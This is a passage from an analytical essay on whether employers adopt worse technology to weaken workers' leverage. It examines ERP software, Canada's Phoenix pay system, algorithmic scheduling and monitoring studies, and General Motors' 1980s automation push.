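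*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2014), a much larger study, appears to have found the opposite. Nicholas Bloom, Luis Garicano, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen used data on about 1,000 manufacturers in the United States and Europe. They reasoned that better information helps people solve more problems without asking a superior, while better communication makes it easier to pass problems up. As they expected, companies with ERP gave local managers more autonomy, while internal data networks were associated with less autonomy.

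Companies that already trusted their local managers might have been more likely to buy ERP. Bloom and his colleagues tried to rule this out by using distance from SAP's home town in Germany, since companies closer to it were more likely to have ERP for reasons unrelated to how they were run. They still found an association between ERP and local autonomy.

But the people who gained autonomy in that study were plant managers. Bloom and his colleagues measured, for instance, how much a plant manager could invest without permission from headquarters. For production workers, they studied a different technology, computer-aided design and manufacturing. Their results and Sia's can both be right, because ERP can move decisions from headquarters to plant managers without giving any to workers. A plant manager with a full record of the plant's orders and stock has less need to consult headquarters,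 while a storekeeper in the same plant has to follow the steps on the screen.

### Two bad launches and the average

FoxMeyer, a Texas drug wholesaler with annual sales of about $5 billion, began installing R/3 in 1993 along with new warehouse automation. It budgeted about $65 million and spent more than $100 million. Its old mainframe could process 420,000 orders a night, but the new software reportedly could process only 10,000. FoxMeyer filed for bankruptcy in August 1996, and a competitor, McKesson, bought its main business for about $80 million in cash.

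Judy Scott's *The FoxMeyer Drugs' Bankruptcy* (1999) examines whether ERP was to blame. FoxMeyer had lost a customer that accounted for over 15% of its business, and it had underbid for a large hospital contract because it expected savings from the ERP project. But Scott also describes how the automation threatened warehouse workers' jobs. As the company closed three warehouses and moved their stock to the first automated one, disgruntled workers damaged goods, orders went unfilled, and $34 million of inventory was lost. FoxMeyer still depended on these workers during the move, although they were about to lose that leverage permanently.

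Consultants advised Hershey, the chocolate maker, to take four years over a $112 million project that combined R/3 with two other companies' software, but Hershey allowed 30 months. It switched on the last and largest parts together in July 1999, just as shops were ordering for Halloween. Hershey then couldn't deliver about $100 million worth of candy that it had in stock, and third-quarter profit fell by 19%. Part of the trouble reportedly was that staff had always coped with the holiday rush by putting candy in spare rooms and other temporary spaces, which nobody had entered in the system as storage. Hershey upgraded the same software in 2002 without any serious disruption.

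Hershey's recovery is closer to the usual pattern than FoxMeyer's collapse. In *The Impact of Enterprise Information Technology Adoption on Operational Performance* (2002), Andrew McAfee followed one American manufacturer through its software launch. Immediately afterward, orders took longer and more of them shipped late, but within months the company was doing better on both measures than before the launch.

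In *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning* (2002), Lorin Hitt, D. J. Wu and Xiaoge Zhou compared many American companies and found that those that had bought R/3 licenses performed better than those that hadn't on many measures, including productivity. There was some sign that performance dropped shortly after installation. Better-run companies may have been more likely to buy R/3, and Hitt and his colleagues had little data on later years. Even so, neither study suggests that ERP usually works worse than what it replaces. Most companies that bought it therefore don't meet the first of the three conditions, that the tool performed worse than an available alternative.

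### Canada's Phoenix pay system

The Canadian government's Phoenix pay system clearly does meet it. Phoenix was a heavily customized version of PeopleSoft, a commercial product. It handled only pay, but it standardized work across the government the way a full ERP system does. Auditors studied it in unusual detail and read the emails of ten senior executives. Sums below are in Canadian dollars.

In 2009 the Canadian government began to replace the 40-year-old system that paid its 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. It combined two projects, one to install new software everywhere and one to move the pay work of 46 departments to a single center in Miramichi, New Brunswick. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge, explains in *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026) that the old system was failing and that turnover was high among pay advisers, who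 process pay and correct errors. The choice of Miramichi was political. Stephen Harper, then prime minister, presented the center as a replacement for jobs the town would lose when his government closed the national gun registry there.

The government expected to save $70 million a year, mainly by employing fewer advisers. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), the government eliminated about 1,200 adviser positions in the 46 departments by early 2016 and replaced them with 460 advisers and 90 support staff in Miramichi. The other 55 departments kept their own advisers, about 800 in total.

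The savings depended on an optimistic forecast. Each adviser had looked after 184 employees' files on average. The department expected each to handle 200 once the work was in one place, and at least 400 with Phoenix, which would have let 460 advisers cover all 184,000 employees in the 46 departments. But many of the experienced advisers didn't move to Miramichi, and their replacements were new to the job. By July 2015 the department knew that each adviser there could manage only about 150 files, so the center could handle 69,000 of the 92,000 files it already had, and another 92,000 were due to arrive.

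In 2012 IBM, the contractor, said Phoenix would cost $274 million to build and install, but the government had approved only $155 million. Instead of asking for more money, the three executives who ran the project removed or postponed more than 100 functions, cut staff, left some functions untested, and shortened the time between the two stages of the launch from seven months to two.

The Auditor General later checked 111 of the 984 functions that Phoenix was supposed to have at launch. Thirty were missing, and a fifth of the other 81 had failed their tests and were not retested. Nobody had tested the system as a whole. The executives had planned a trial in one department, but in June 2015 they canceled it because Phoenix had serious defects and rescheduling the trial would have delayed the launch.

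Fourteen departments and agencies raised significant concerns in January 2016. In February the consulting firm Gartner warned that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or on time. It advised starting with a few departments that had simple pay and running the old system alongside the new one to compare results. After telling their deputy minister that everything was ready, the executives launched Phoenix in 34 departments later that month. They launched it in the other 67 in April.

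Officials had given other senior civil servants several reasons not to wait, including that the government lacked the money and pay advisers to keep the old system running. The government had made delay much harder by removing the advisers early.

### What went wrong with pay

The Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017) describes how pay changes were processed for employees of the 46 departments after centralization. Suppose a clerk fills in for her supervisor for six weeks and is owed the higher rate, called acting pay. Someone submits a request, and her department enters the details in its own personnel system. An adviser in Miramichi then enters more data in Phoenix, which calculates the pay. Her department reviews the amount and authorizes payment. Before centralization, an adviser in her own department could have entered the change directly. Under the new arrangement,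 the department could see that her pay was wrong but had no direct access to the system to fix it.

Phoenix handled acting pay badly, although it wasn't an especially unusual case. Departments often sent their requests late, but Phoenix couldn't process acting pay retroactively until March 2017. Even then, 40% of requests needed some manual work. About a quarter of all outstanding requests involved acting pay. Phoenix also couldn't automatically apply the complicated shift rules for groups such as nurses and prison officers, who made up almost 10% of federal employees.

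Departments found workarounds. The prison service adapted its own shift-work program to send data to Phoenix, and Statistics Canada used its existing pay system for the temporary workers it hired for the 2016 census. But the advisers often could not get into parts of Phoenix for about five of every ten working days, because entering some kinds of data while it calculated pay had caused errors.

The number of outstanding requests had been growing before the software arrived:

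| Date | Stage | Outstanding requests | Employees affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Miramichi fully staffed | 41,774 | 15,480 |
| January 2016 | Just before Phoenix | 95,589 | 35,912 |
| April 2016 | Phoenix in all departments | 206,223 | 72,182 |
| June 2017 | End of the audit | 494,534 | 152,517 |

Some of the increase in 2015 came from departments transferring their files and old requests to Miramichi. But the Auditor General found that centralization was already causing delays, and the advisers in Miramichi were complaining of overwork before they had used Phoenix.

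In an audit sample from the financial year ending in March 2017, 62% of employees received the wrong pay at least once. The share with an error in any given paycheck rose from about 30% in April 2016 to 51% a year later. By June 2017, the government owed underpaid employees $228 million, and overpaid employees owed the government $295 million.

### The cost so far

By 2017 the government had hired, reassigned or planned to add nearly 1,400 people to deal with pay problems, more than the 1,200 positions it had eliminated. Departments expected to spend $540 million over three years, which the Auditor General correctly predicted wouldn't be enough. A Senate committee later put the cost at $2.2 billion (IT World Canada, *Phoenix failure will cost government $2.2 billion*). By June 2025 a senior official was estimating that taxpayers had spent about $5.1 billion on processing the errors (Duggan,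 2025).

In the year to March 2025 alone, the Government of Canada spent $937.5 million on its Phoenix pay system, according to its *Phoenix pay system expenditures, 2024–25*. About $166 million of that was for ordinary pay work. The remaining $771 million is 11 times the annual saving the government had expected, and it doesn't include compensation for employees or the cost of a replacement.

The government now plans to replace Phoenix with another commercial system, Dayforce. The Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) gives a preliminary cost estimate of more than $4.2 billion, which leaves out important costs of moving departments to the new system. Some of that money will also replace 30 personnel systems, so not all of it is a cost of Phoenix.

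Pay is more accurate than it was, but how accurate depends on the measure. Public Services and Procurement Canada reports an average accuracy of 98.4% at the end of 2025. Auditor General Karen Hogan told members of parliament that her office's 2025 audit found errors in the pay of 29% of individuals (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #28 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*). The two figures may be compatible. If 98.4% of paychecks are right and the errors fall at random, about a third of employees will have at least one wrong paycheck among the 26 they receive in a year.

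In March 2026 the pay center still had 206,000 transactions waiting, 92,000 of them more than a year old. That month The Canadian Press (2026) reported that one Transport Canada employee was disputing a demand to repay $35,000 in overpayments dating back to 2017.

### Did leverage count?

Phoenix meets the first condition. The Auditor General found it less efficient and more costly than the system it replaced. The government couldn't have kept a 40-year-old system forever, but that system was still paying people in February 2016, and the executives could have asked for money to run it longer.

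Officials also knew enough to meet the second condition by the time they launched Phoenix. They went ahead against clear evidence that critical functions were missing, that tests had failed and that the Miramichi advisers were falling behind. They had much less reason to expect such problems when they began to centralize the work in 2012, and they decided to cut the advisers by gambling on a forecast.

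There's no good evidence for the third condition. The planned savings came from employing fewer advisers, and the forecast didn't depend on the remaining advisers accepting lower pay or losing a future dispute. The Auditor General blamed executives who put the budget and schedule ahead of whether the system worked. But that audit didn't examine the events that led to centralization, so the fact that it doesn't mention leverage can't settle whether the condition was met.

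*Ten years after Phoenix*, by PIPSC, a union of professional public servants, blames cost-cutting and the loss of internal expertise before the system was ready, rather than a desire to take control from workers. The unions had good reason to allege such a motive if they saw one.

The plan was also a poor way to reduce workers' leverage. It made 460 advisers in one town responsible for the pay of about 70% of federal employees, so a strike or a wave of resignations there would do more damage than one in any single department would have done before. When the software failed, the government needed those advisers even more, and in 2017 it agreed to pay bonuses to recruit and keep them.

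Under Phoenix, the government also remained bound by its agreements with the unions. The system had to apply more than 80,000 pay rules from over 105 collective agreements and other contracts. Officials have wanted simpler rules ever since, but by September 2025 the Treasury Board, which acts as the employer, hadn't reached a consensus with the unions on most of the changes it wanted. The government is therefore paying almost $4 million a year for additions to Dayforce so that it can apply the existing rules.

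Phoenix is much stronger evidence that removing experienced staff too early is dangerous. It would have gone badly even without the job cuts, because it lacked important functions. Paycheck errors also increased in departments that had kept their own advisers, and the two such departments in the 2017 audit had serious difficulties. Nobody has published a comparison of the backlogs in departments with and without their own advisers, so it is unclear how much the job cuts added. But the Miramichi center was falling behind before the launch, and afterward the government had too few people who knew how to correct the errors by hand. ERP therefore offers little support for the claim that employers knowingly choose worse tools to weaken workers. An employer who only wants to save on wages can do just as much harm by cutting experienced staff before the new system works.

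## Does managing workers by algorithm improve performance?

ERP software imposes fixed steps on orders and invoices. Algorithmic management similarly controls workers, using software to schedule, direct, monitor, rate or discipline them. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), an OECD survey of managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries, found that 90% of the American firms used at least one such tool. Most managers thought the tools had improved their decisions, but over a quarter worried that nobody was clearly accountable for the software's mistakes, and a similar share couldn't easily follow its logic. Managers' opinions of their own tools are weak evidence, and several experiments provide better evidence.

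### Which decisions the software takes over

Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020), in *Algorithms at Work*, reviewed research on how employers use software to direct, evaluate and discipline workers. A worker might meet the software in this order:

1. It schedules. The software forecasts how busy a shop will be and fills the shifts. The supervisor no longer decides who works on Saturday, so an employee can't settle it with the supervisor either.
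2. It assigns. Uber's app didn't show drivers where a passenger was going until they accepted the trip, so they couldn't judge whether it would pay. In Amazon's large warehouses, software put goods wherever there was space, and workers could no longer use their own knowledge to find things.
3. It monitors. At one warehouse company, handheld scanners recorded whether workers were late or searched the wrong bin, and alerted a manager when someone's score stayed low. The supervisor had less say over what to notice and what to overlook.
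4. It rates. One online marketplace for freelancers replaced its star ratings with a secret formula, so they no longer knew what counted as good work. On many platforms, customers' ratings replace a supervisor's judgment.
5. It disciplines. Ride-hailing platforms cut off drivers whose average rating or acceptance rate fell too low. No supervisor decided whether a bad week deserved an exception.

Algorithmic management takes decisions away from supervisors as well as workers. Kellogg and colleagues argue that this makes software harsher than the rulebooks it replaces, because workers could ask a human manager to bend a rule.

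Software can also detect patterns that people miss. Crisis Text Line, an American charity, used it to decide which messages its volunteer counselors should read first. The software identified the word "ibuprofen" as 16 times more likely than "suicide" to signal a need for emergency help. The wait for people at high risk fell from 120 seconds to 39.

A conflict over software doesn't show who was right about it. At one telecommunications company, salespeople only appeared to follow software that told them which customers to pursue. They couldn't see how it chose those customers, and its recommendations often contradicted their judgment. The company eventually fired many of them, which shows that it had the power to do so but not whether the software chose customers better than they did.

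Much of this research covers platforms such as Uber. In *Between control and participation*, Krzywdzinski (2024) objects that it also tends to treat the software as a contest between management and workers, and neglects how human managers use the software and negotiate over it. In ordinary companies, those managers can make a large difference.

### The Gap experiment

At Gap, the American clothing chain, headquarters forecast each store's sales and used the forecast to set a weekly budget of working hours. Software then divided the hours among staff based on when they had said they could work. The schedules changed from day to day and week to week. Store managers could edit them, but the software did not account for differences in skill and made it hard to copy the previous week's schedule. If a store exceeded its budgeted hours, an email to the whole district highlighted its name in red.

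Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, tested whether steadier schedules would hurt business. Their experiment ran from November 2015 to August 2016 in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago. They randomly assigned 16 stores to the new scheduling practices and nine to a comparison group. Three more stores, which had helped develop the practices, kept using them, bringing the treatment group to 19.

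Just before the experiment, Gap had told all its American stores to publish schedules two weeks ahead and to stop using on-call shifts, which managers could cancel a few hours before they began. The comparison stores followed these rules too, so the experiment measured the effect of five further changes:

- Staff could swap shifts through an app without asking a manager, and managers could use it to offer extra shifts.
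- Managers tried to use the same starting and finishing times every day.
- They tried to give each employee similar days and hours from week to week.
- They gave a core group of part-time staff a soft guarantee of at least 20 hours a week.
- Thirteen stores received extra staff at times when their sales records suggested they were losing customers.

The scheduling software kept running throughout. In the treatment stores, managers overrode some or all of its schedule more often than not.

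Schedules became only slightly steadier. Even at the experiment's peak, the chance that an employee's shifts fell at the same time of day was 66% in treatment stores and 62% in other stores. After a schedule was posted, 41% of shifts started or ended at least 15 minutes earlier or later than planned in weeks with the new practices, compared with 46% in other weeks.

The effect on business was larger. Williams and her colleagues estimated that median sales rose by 7% and that labor productivity, measured as sales per hour worked, rose by 5%, or $6.20 on an average of about $125. The extra staff cost roughly $31,200 in total, not counting the time managers spent on the changes, and the estimated gain in revenue was $2.9 million.

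A later analysis, *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan et al., 2022), put the rise in sales at only 3.3%, but also found that stores used 1.8% less labor, so productivity still rose by 5.1%. This estimate is safer because the analysis compared stores by the group they were assigned to, regardless of how much of the plan each manager carried out.

Managers attributed the improvement to regular shifts. People who worked them knew where the stock was, and some came in on time more often because they could take the same bus every day. Experienced staff became less likely to leave, although overall turnover didn't change. Managers also saved time, with one saying that writing the schedule now took an hour and a half instead of three or four hours.

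In the experiment, the software still wrote the first draft of each schedule, and the app for swapping shifts was itself an algorithmic tool, so the results don't show how stores would perform without software. All five changes also came together, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from overriding the schedule and how much from, say, the extra staff. With only nine comparison stores, the exact percentages are uncertain too. Still, sales per hour rose clearly when stores moved modestly away from the software's schedules, so the original schedules were probably costing Gap money.

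### Why would a company keep schedules that cost it money?

Changes in the number of shoppers explained only 30% of the variation in a store's weekly hours. Managers blamed much of the rest on headquarters changing deliveries, promotions and executives' visits after they had published their schedules. One manager expected a delivery of 250 boxes and received 11. Another got four days' notice of an executive's visit and added 100 to 150 hours of work to prepare.

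Managers at headquarters could see every hour of pay but not the sales lost when customers left because nobody found their size. Williams and colleagues concluded that scheduling software generally omits such costs. A company that wanted only profit could therefore choose a bad schedule by mistake.

Short, unpredictable hours may still give managers leverage, because about half of the part-time staff wanted more hours and managers could withhold them. But these schedules also took some control away from managers. In the staff survey, 49% of part-time employees had a second job. When one manager asked people to stay late, some refused because they had to go to their other jobs or collect their children.

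Gap also helped pay for the experiment and opened its records to the researchers, which it would have had little reason to do if it valued unstable schedules as a way to control workers. It later cut the required notice for schedules from two weeks to ten days, but it also began to offer extra hours to existing staff before hiring anyone new.

Gap's old schedules therefore probably meet the first of the three conditions, that the tool performed worse than an available alternative. The second condition is doubtful because, although researchers had warned for years that understaffed stores lose sales, no earlier experiment had tested a package like this one. There is no good evidence for the third, that weakening workers' leverage influenced Gap's choice.

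### Does closer monitoring help?

Electronic monitoring is supposed to make people work harder and more honestly. In *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (2023), Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined results from 94 groups, more than 23,000 people in all, and found no evidence that monitoring improved performance. It increased stress, whatever form it took. Workers had better attitudes when employers were open about the monitoring and kept it less intrusive.

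An average effect near zero can hide gains in some workplaces and losses in others. *The Invisible Eye?* (Bhave, 2014), for instance, linked more frequent monitoring to better performance, including in call centers. Even when monitoring doesn't raise output, an employer may profit from it if easier supervision lets the employer pay workers less, as in Bowles's model. Two large field studies help explain why the results differ.

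American law limits how long truck drivers may drive, and for decades they recorded their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. From December 2017, the federal government required nearly all heavy trucks to carry electronic logs, which are much harder to manipulate. Regulators expected the rule to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

*Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) used crash records and four million roadside inspections to compare small trucking companies with eight large ones that had installed monitoring devices years earlier. Among companies with a single truck, violations of the limits on hours fell by 43%, but unsafe-driving violations, such as speeding and following too closely, rose by 26%, according to the University of Arkansas' summary, *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring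 Devices*.

That response is easy to understand when drivers are paid by the mile. Suppose a driver needs to cover 600 miles and has ten legal hours left. With a paper log, he could drive for 11 hours at an average of about 55 miles an hour and write down ten. With an electronic log, he has to average 60 or cover fewer miles and earn less.

Crashes among small companies didn't fall and may have risen. Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, reported increases of 11.6% for independent owner-operators and 9% for companies with two to 20 trucks. Crashes are rare, so these figures are less certain than the change in violations. Police might have issued more speeding tickets for other reasons, but that should have affected the large companies too.

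The government imposed these logs, so they are weak evidence of why employers choose technology. Many of the drivers who reacted most strongly owned their trucks and had no boss to threaten with a strike. But the rule may have helped other companies extend their control. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* argues that once trucking companies had to buy the devices, they could build on them to monitor drivers much more widely.

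The second study found that monitoring helped. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) examined 392 restaurants belonging to five companies that installed software to detect theft by staff. A waiter might, for example, cancel a cash sale in the system and keep the money. The restaurants installed the software at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had it with those that didn't yet.

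Theft fell and productivity rose, mainly because existing staff changed their behavior, not because the restaurants replaced them. An earlier draft of the study reported that revenue rose by about 7%, or nearly $3,000 a week per restaurant, far more than the value of the thefts that stopped. One likely reason is that waiters who could no longer steal had to earn more from tips by selling more and serving customers better. Honest staff might also have worked harder once they saw that stealing was no longer profitable. The companies chose when to install the software, so other improvements made at the same time could explain the results, but only if they followed the same staggered timetable.

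### When managers overrule the software

Managers at Gap appear to have improved the software's schedules by changing them, but recruiters who overruled a hiring test did worse. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, working paper 2015, journal article 2018) studied 15 firms that hired people for one kind of simple service job, similar to data entry or call-center work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their skills, their personality and how they would handle situations at work. Software rated them green, yellow or red, based on which answers had predicted success among earlier workers. Recruiters saw the rating but could hire anyone they wanted.

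Half of the workers in these jobs stayed no more than 99 days, though the firms paid for weeks of training. When locations adopted the test, the people they hired stayed substantially longer. Among workers who had left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer on average than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red.

Hoffman and colleagues then looked at recruiters' exceptions, cases where a recruiter hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. Recruiters who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even after adjusting for applicant quality. They should have hired better people if they made exceptions only when they knew something useful. For some of the firms, the researchers also had data on each worker's hourly output, and they found no sign that exceptions brought in more productive people.

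The researchers couldn't see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have happened because the best applicants turned the firm down. Recruiters also weren't randomly assigned to follow or ignore the test. They tested for both problems and still concluded that many exceptions came from bias or error.

More recent evidence also favors standardized hiring. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters still decided whom to hire. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers and 18% more people starting work, and the share still employed after 30 days rose by 17%. When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI. However, about 7% of the AI interviews had technical problems, and some people hung up when they realized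 they were talking to a machine. Overall, the firm gained by taking interviews away from recruiters while leaving them the final decision.

Software can also outperform people with long experience. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a car parts retailer whose merchants could change the software's recommendations. Their changes reduced profit by 5.77% overall. The changes raised profit on newer products whose sales were still growing, but lowered it on mature and declining products, for which the software had a long sales history.

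George Mason University's account of the experiment, *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), suggests dividing the work differently. Buyers could choose which products to stock, since they hear things about the market that aren't in the software's data, and the software could then distribute the stock among the stores. Buyers would make fewer decisions but could spend more time finding new products and negotiating with suppliers.

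### Why the results differ

Whether managing workers by algorithm improves performance depends partly on what the software measures. Truck drivers and waiters both responded to monitoring by changing something the system didn't track. The drivers drove faster, which put other people at risk, while the waiters apparently sold more, which their employers wanted. They responded differently mostly because of how they were paid and what else they could do to earn money. An employer can predict some of the harm by asking how a worker would make up for income lost to monitoring.

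The evidence in favor of software also depends on what is measured. The hiring test was good at finding people who would stay, which matters when training is expensive and the median worker leaves after about three months. But some applicants may stay longer partly because they have nowhere better to go. They would also have less bargaining power, though nothing in the study indicates that the firms wanted that.

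Whether an algorithm improves performance also depends on how unusual the case is. *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing* describes an experiment with software that imitated a salesperson's pricing decisions. The software usually made more profit than the person it copied because it applied the same rules more consistently, but leaving the price to a human was better when the product was uncommon or the client was unfamiliar. An average made up mostly of routine sales can hide this weakness, just as the hypothetical packing machine's results on routine orders hid its trouble with odd ones.

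The best arrangement may be to let people overrule the software only in certain cases. At Zalando, a large European online retailer, algorithms set most prices but managers can change them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues found in two field experiments that some of these changes improved results and others made them worse. They could also predict which changes were likely to help or hurt, so a company could block the harmful ones and still benefit from what its managers know.

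The people who overrule the software also need to have information it lacks. Gap's managers knew who was good with customers and who was quick at the till, and they saw the effects of a bad schedule the same week. The recruiters in the hiring study probably didn't manage the people they hired, so they had less chance to learn from their mistakes. Gap's managers also had training and a plan to follow. Their success supports letting informed managers change a schedule for a purpose, but not letting them follow every hunch.

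But better software can make that knowledge less valuable. Columbia Business School's *Dealing Data* describes a company whose sales staff could adjust its list prices for individual customers. Researchers calculated that the company could have earned up to 27% more profit by using its existing information to set a separate price for each market than it did by leaving the adjustments to its staff. Although this figure doesn't come from a trial, it means that people who outperform a crude system may still do worse than a good one.

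### Who keeps the gain?

Software that works well can still weaken workers' position. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns et al., 2025) analyzed about 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in Britain. In 2023 Uber introduced dynamic pricing there, using software to vary passengers' fares and drivers' pay from trip to trip. Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%, and on some trips Uber took more than half. After inflation, drivers earned less per hour than before, and they spent more of their time waiting for passengers.

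Some of that fall could have come from more drivers competing for the same trips. But when drivers knew that Uber took a quarter of every fare, they could object to that figure and, as a group, demand a lower one. They have much less to bargain over when the share changes with every trip and nobody outside the company knows the formula. The study offers no reason to think that passengers got a less reliable service, so this isn't a case of automation that works worse. It does suggest that a company can use software to take a larger share of what workers produce without accepting a worse tool.

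## Is weakening workers the motive, or do other causes explain the same choices?

McCormick and Boeing left good evidence that they wanted to reduce their workers' leverage. Gap's old schedules and Phoenix clearly performed badly, but nothing suggests that anyone chose them to weaken workers. Other causes can therefore lead an employer to choose a poor tool, and they may also have contributed to the choices that critics attribute to leverage.

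### What each explanation predicts

Several explanations fit an employer who buys a machine that disappoints. They are worth separating only where they predict different things.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Weaker labor leverage | Employers buy more after strikes or union victories, and keep a poor tool as long as their workers are strong |
| Lower cost | Buying follows wages and machine prices, whether or not the workers can strike |
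| Mistaken optimism | Forecasts turn out far too high, and employers drop or repair the tool once they see the results |
| Imitation | Buying comes in waves that include employers with no labor trouble |
| Managers' taste for authority | Managers keep control at a loss even where workers have no leverage |
| A wish for uniform records | Buying follows audits, mergers and new regulations, and the employer doesn't much care who writes the procedures |

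Cost is the hardest explanation to separate from leverage, because a strike that wins a raise also makes machines cheaper relative to workers. The increase in machine purchases after strikes therefore fits either explanation. But an employer who cares only about cost should be satisfied with lower wages, while one who cares about leverage will want more. Cost alone doesn't explain why Boeing asked its machinists for a promise not to strike as well as slower pay growth, or why McCormick granted his molders' raise but refused to let the union limit whom he hired.

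The prediction about poor results also needs care, because employers can respond the same way for different reasons. By Winner's account, McCormick gave up his molding machines after three years, when the union was already gone. He may have been correcting a mistake, but he also no longer needed the machines for leverage. Dropping a bad machine is good evidence of an honest mistake only if the workers are still strong at the time. Keeping one is ambiguous too, since an executive may do so out of stubbornness rather than to weaken the union.

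### General Motors and its robots

General Motors (GM) is the best-known case of optimism about automation. When Roger Smith became its chief executive in 1981, Japanese carmakers were selling Americans small cars that were cheaper and more reliable than GM's. GM planned to go from 302 robots in 1980 to 14,000 by the end of the decade, according to Assembly Magazine. *GM and the Great Automation Solution*, from Dartmouth's Tuck School, puts GM's spending on new technology and automation at $6 billion in 1983, $9 billion in 1984 and $10 billion in 1985.

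Accounts of the period often quote a total of $45 billion. Helper and Henderson (2014) describe that sum as spending on both acquisitions and automation between 1980 and 1985, so the robots cost less. The full $45 billion was more than the combined stock market value of Toyota and Honda.

GM's new plants started badly. The Hamtramck plant in Detroit opened in 1985 with 260 robots. IndustryWeek's *It Came From Japan!* (2005), drawing on a book by the automotive analyst Maryann Keller, reports that its painting robots painted each other and that another robot smashed the windshields it was supposed to install. Production lines stopped for hours while technicians worked on the software. In November 1986, The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants* reported that two of GM's newest assembly plants had more workers and lower productivity than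 many of its American rivals' older factories.

GM also owned half of a plant whose results were evidence against its plan. In 1984, GM and Toyota had reopened a closed GM factory in Fremont, California, as a joint venture called New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI). Toyota ran the plant with fairly little advanced technology. About 85% of the workers had worked for GM at Fremont, where absenteeism had been about 25%. The United Auto Workers still represented them, and NUMMI rehired the entire union leadership. *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (Adler, 1992) reports comparisons by John Krafcik, a former NUMMI quality engineer.

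| Plant | Hours of labor per car | Reliability rating of its cars |
|---|---|---|
| GM Framingham, Massachusetts | 40.7 | 2.1–3.0 |
| GM Fremont, before it closed | 43.1 | 2.6–3.0 |
| NUMMI | 20.8 | 3.6–3.8 |
| Toyota Takaoka, Japan | 18.0 | 3.8–4.0 |

Some plants had harder cars to build. After Krafcik corrected for that and for other differences, NUMMI still needed 36% fewer hours than Framingham.

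Better organization may not fully explain NUMMI's results. The plant's car was a version of the Corolla, which Toyota had designed to be easy to make. NUMMI's workers also had reason to be afraid. At the end of 1983, 40% of those who had lost their jobs at Fremont were still unemployed, and those who had found work in other industries were earning about 40% less. One NUMMI worker told Adler that managers used the fear of another closure to overload people with work. If he was right, the plant did well partly because its workers had lost leverage. George Nano, who led the union's bargaining committee, replied that plenty of plants had closed and laid people off without any such improvement, because their managers never changed how they ran them. Fear may have helped, but it can't easily explain why the cars were so much better.

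### Was it an honest mistake?

GM's managers could have known by 1985 that the plan was failing, because internal reports that year showed that the Japanese cost advantage hadn't changed after four years of heavy spending. GM kept spending, and in 1986 it was about to exceed its capital budget by roughly $2 billion.

GM had changed course by November 1986. It had canceled a high-technology replacement for two sports cars and dropped a plan to build its next family cars on robot carriers that moved between workstations, returning to an ordinary assembly line instead. Larry Tibbitts, the manager of Hamtramck, said in 1991 that just removing unproved technology had improved production there. The union was still in place, and GM had been through two major strikes in the middle of the decade, so if it had bought the robots mainly to weaken its workers, it still had that reason to keep them. The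 reversal is roughly what we would expect if GM had made an honest mistake and taken a year or two to correct it.

Dartmouth's Tuck School blames the delay on a fairly ordinary problem, a GM board that approved whatever Smith proposed. Insiders held 41% of the seats by 1986, and nearly every outside director sat on another board with a fellow GM director.

GM's accounting made the mistake easier to make. Robert Lutz, a senior executive at several carmakers, recalled that the cost system counted every assembly worker removed as a saving but gave too little weight to the expensive technicians and equipment that replaced them. The possible saving was small in any case, because direct labor was only about 10% of GM's costs, compared with 70% for purchased parts, according to a later estimate that Helper and Henderson cite.

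Some evidence supports a leverage motive. Smith told the union that whenever it asked for another dollar in wages, "a thousand more robots start looking more practical". This was a bargaining threat, though it may also have been a plain statement about prices. Toyota's system would also have given workers more leverage. MacDuffie and Krafcik (1992), in *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High-Performance Manufacturing*, call it "fragile" because it keeps so few spare parts that a small disruption can stop the whole plant. Toyota's Takaoka plant held about two hours' worth of parts, while GM had designed its factories to hold several weeks' worth. A company afraid of strikes might well prefer robots and large stocks of parts.

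But a company that afraid would hardly have joined NUMMI, or committed billions of dollars to Saturn, a new car division that also tried to reinvent labor relations. Helper and Henderson offer a different reason for GM's slowness. For years its managers denied that Toyota had a better system. When they tried to copy it, they needed relational contracts, which are understandings that rest on trust because courts can't enforce them. A worker who points out how to do a job with fewer people has to believe that the company won't then lay her off. GM had spent decades treating its workers as interchangeable, so it had trouble making such promises believable. On this view, GM's old habit of control made cooperation hard, but no one chose robots to beat the union.

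Robots were not a worse tool in general, either. MacDuffie and Krafcik compared car plants around the world, grouping them by how much of the work they had automated and whether they used lean production, the Toyota approach of keeping small stocks and training workers to find and solve problems.

| | Mass production | Lean production |
|---|---|---|
| Less automated | 41 hours per car, 104 defects per 100 cars | 35 hours, 73 defects |
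| More automated | 30 hours, 79 defects | 22 hours, 49 defects |

Automation reduces labor hours almost by definition, but the more automated plants also had fewer defects, whichever production system they used. The comparison can't prove cause, and very few plants were both lean and lightly automated. It does suggest that Smith was wrong to expect robots alone to bring an improvement that also depended on how people worked.

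### Uniform work without a planning office

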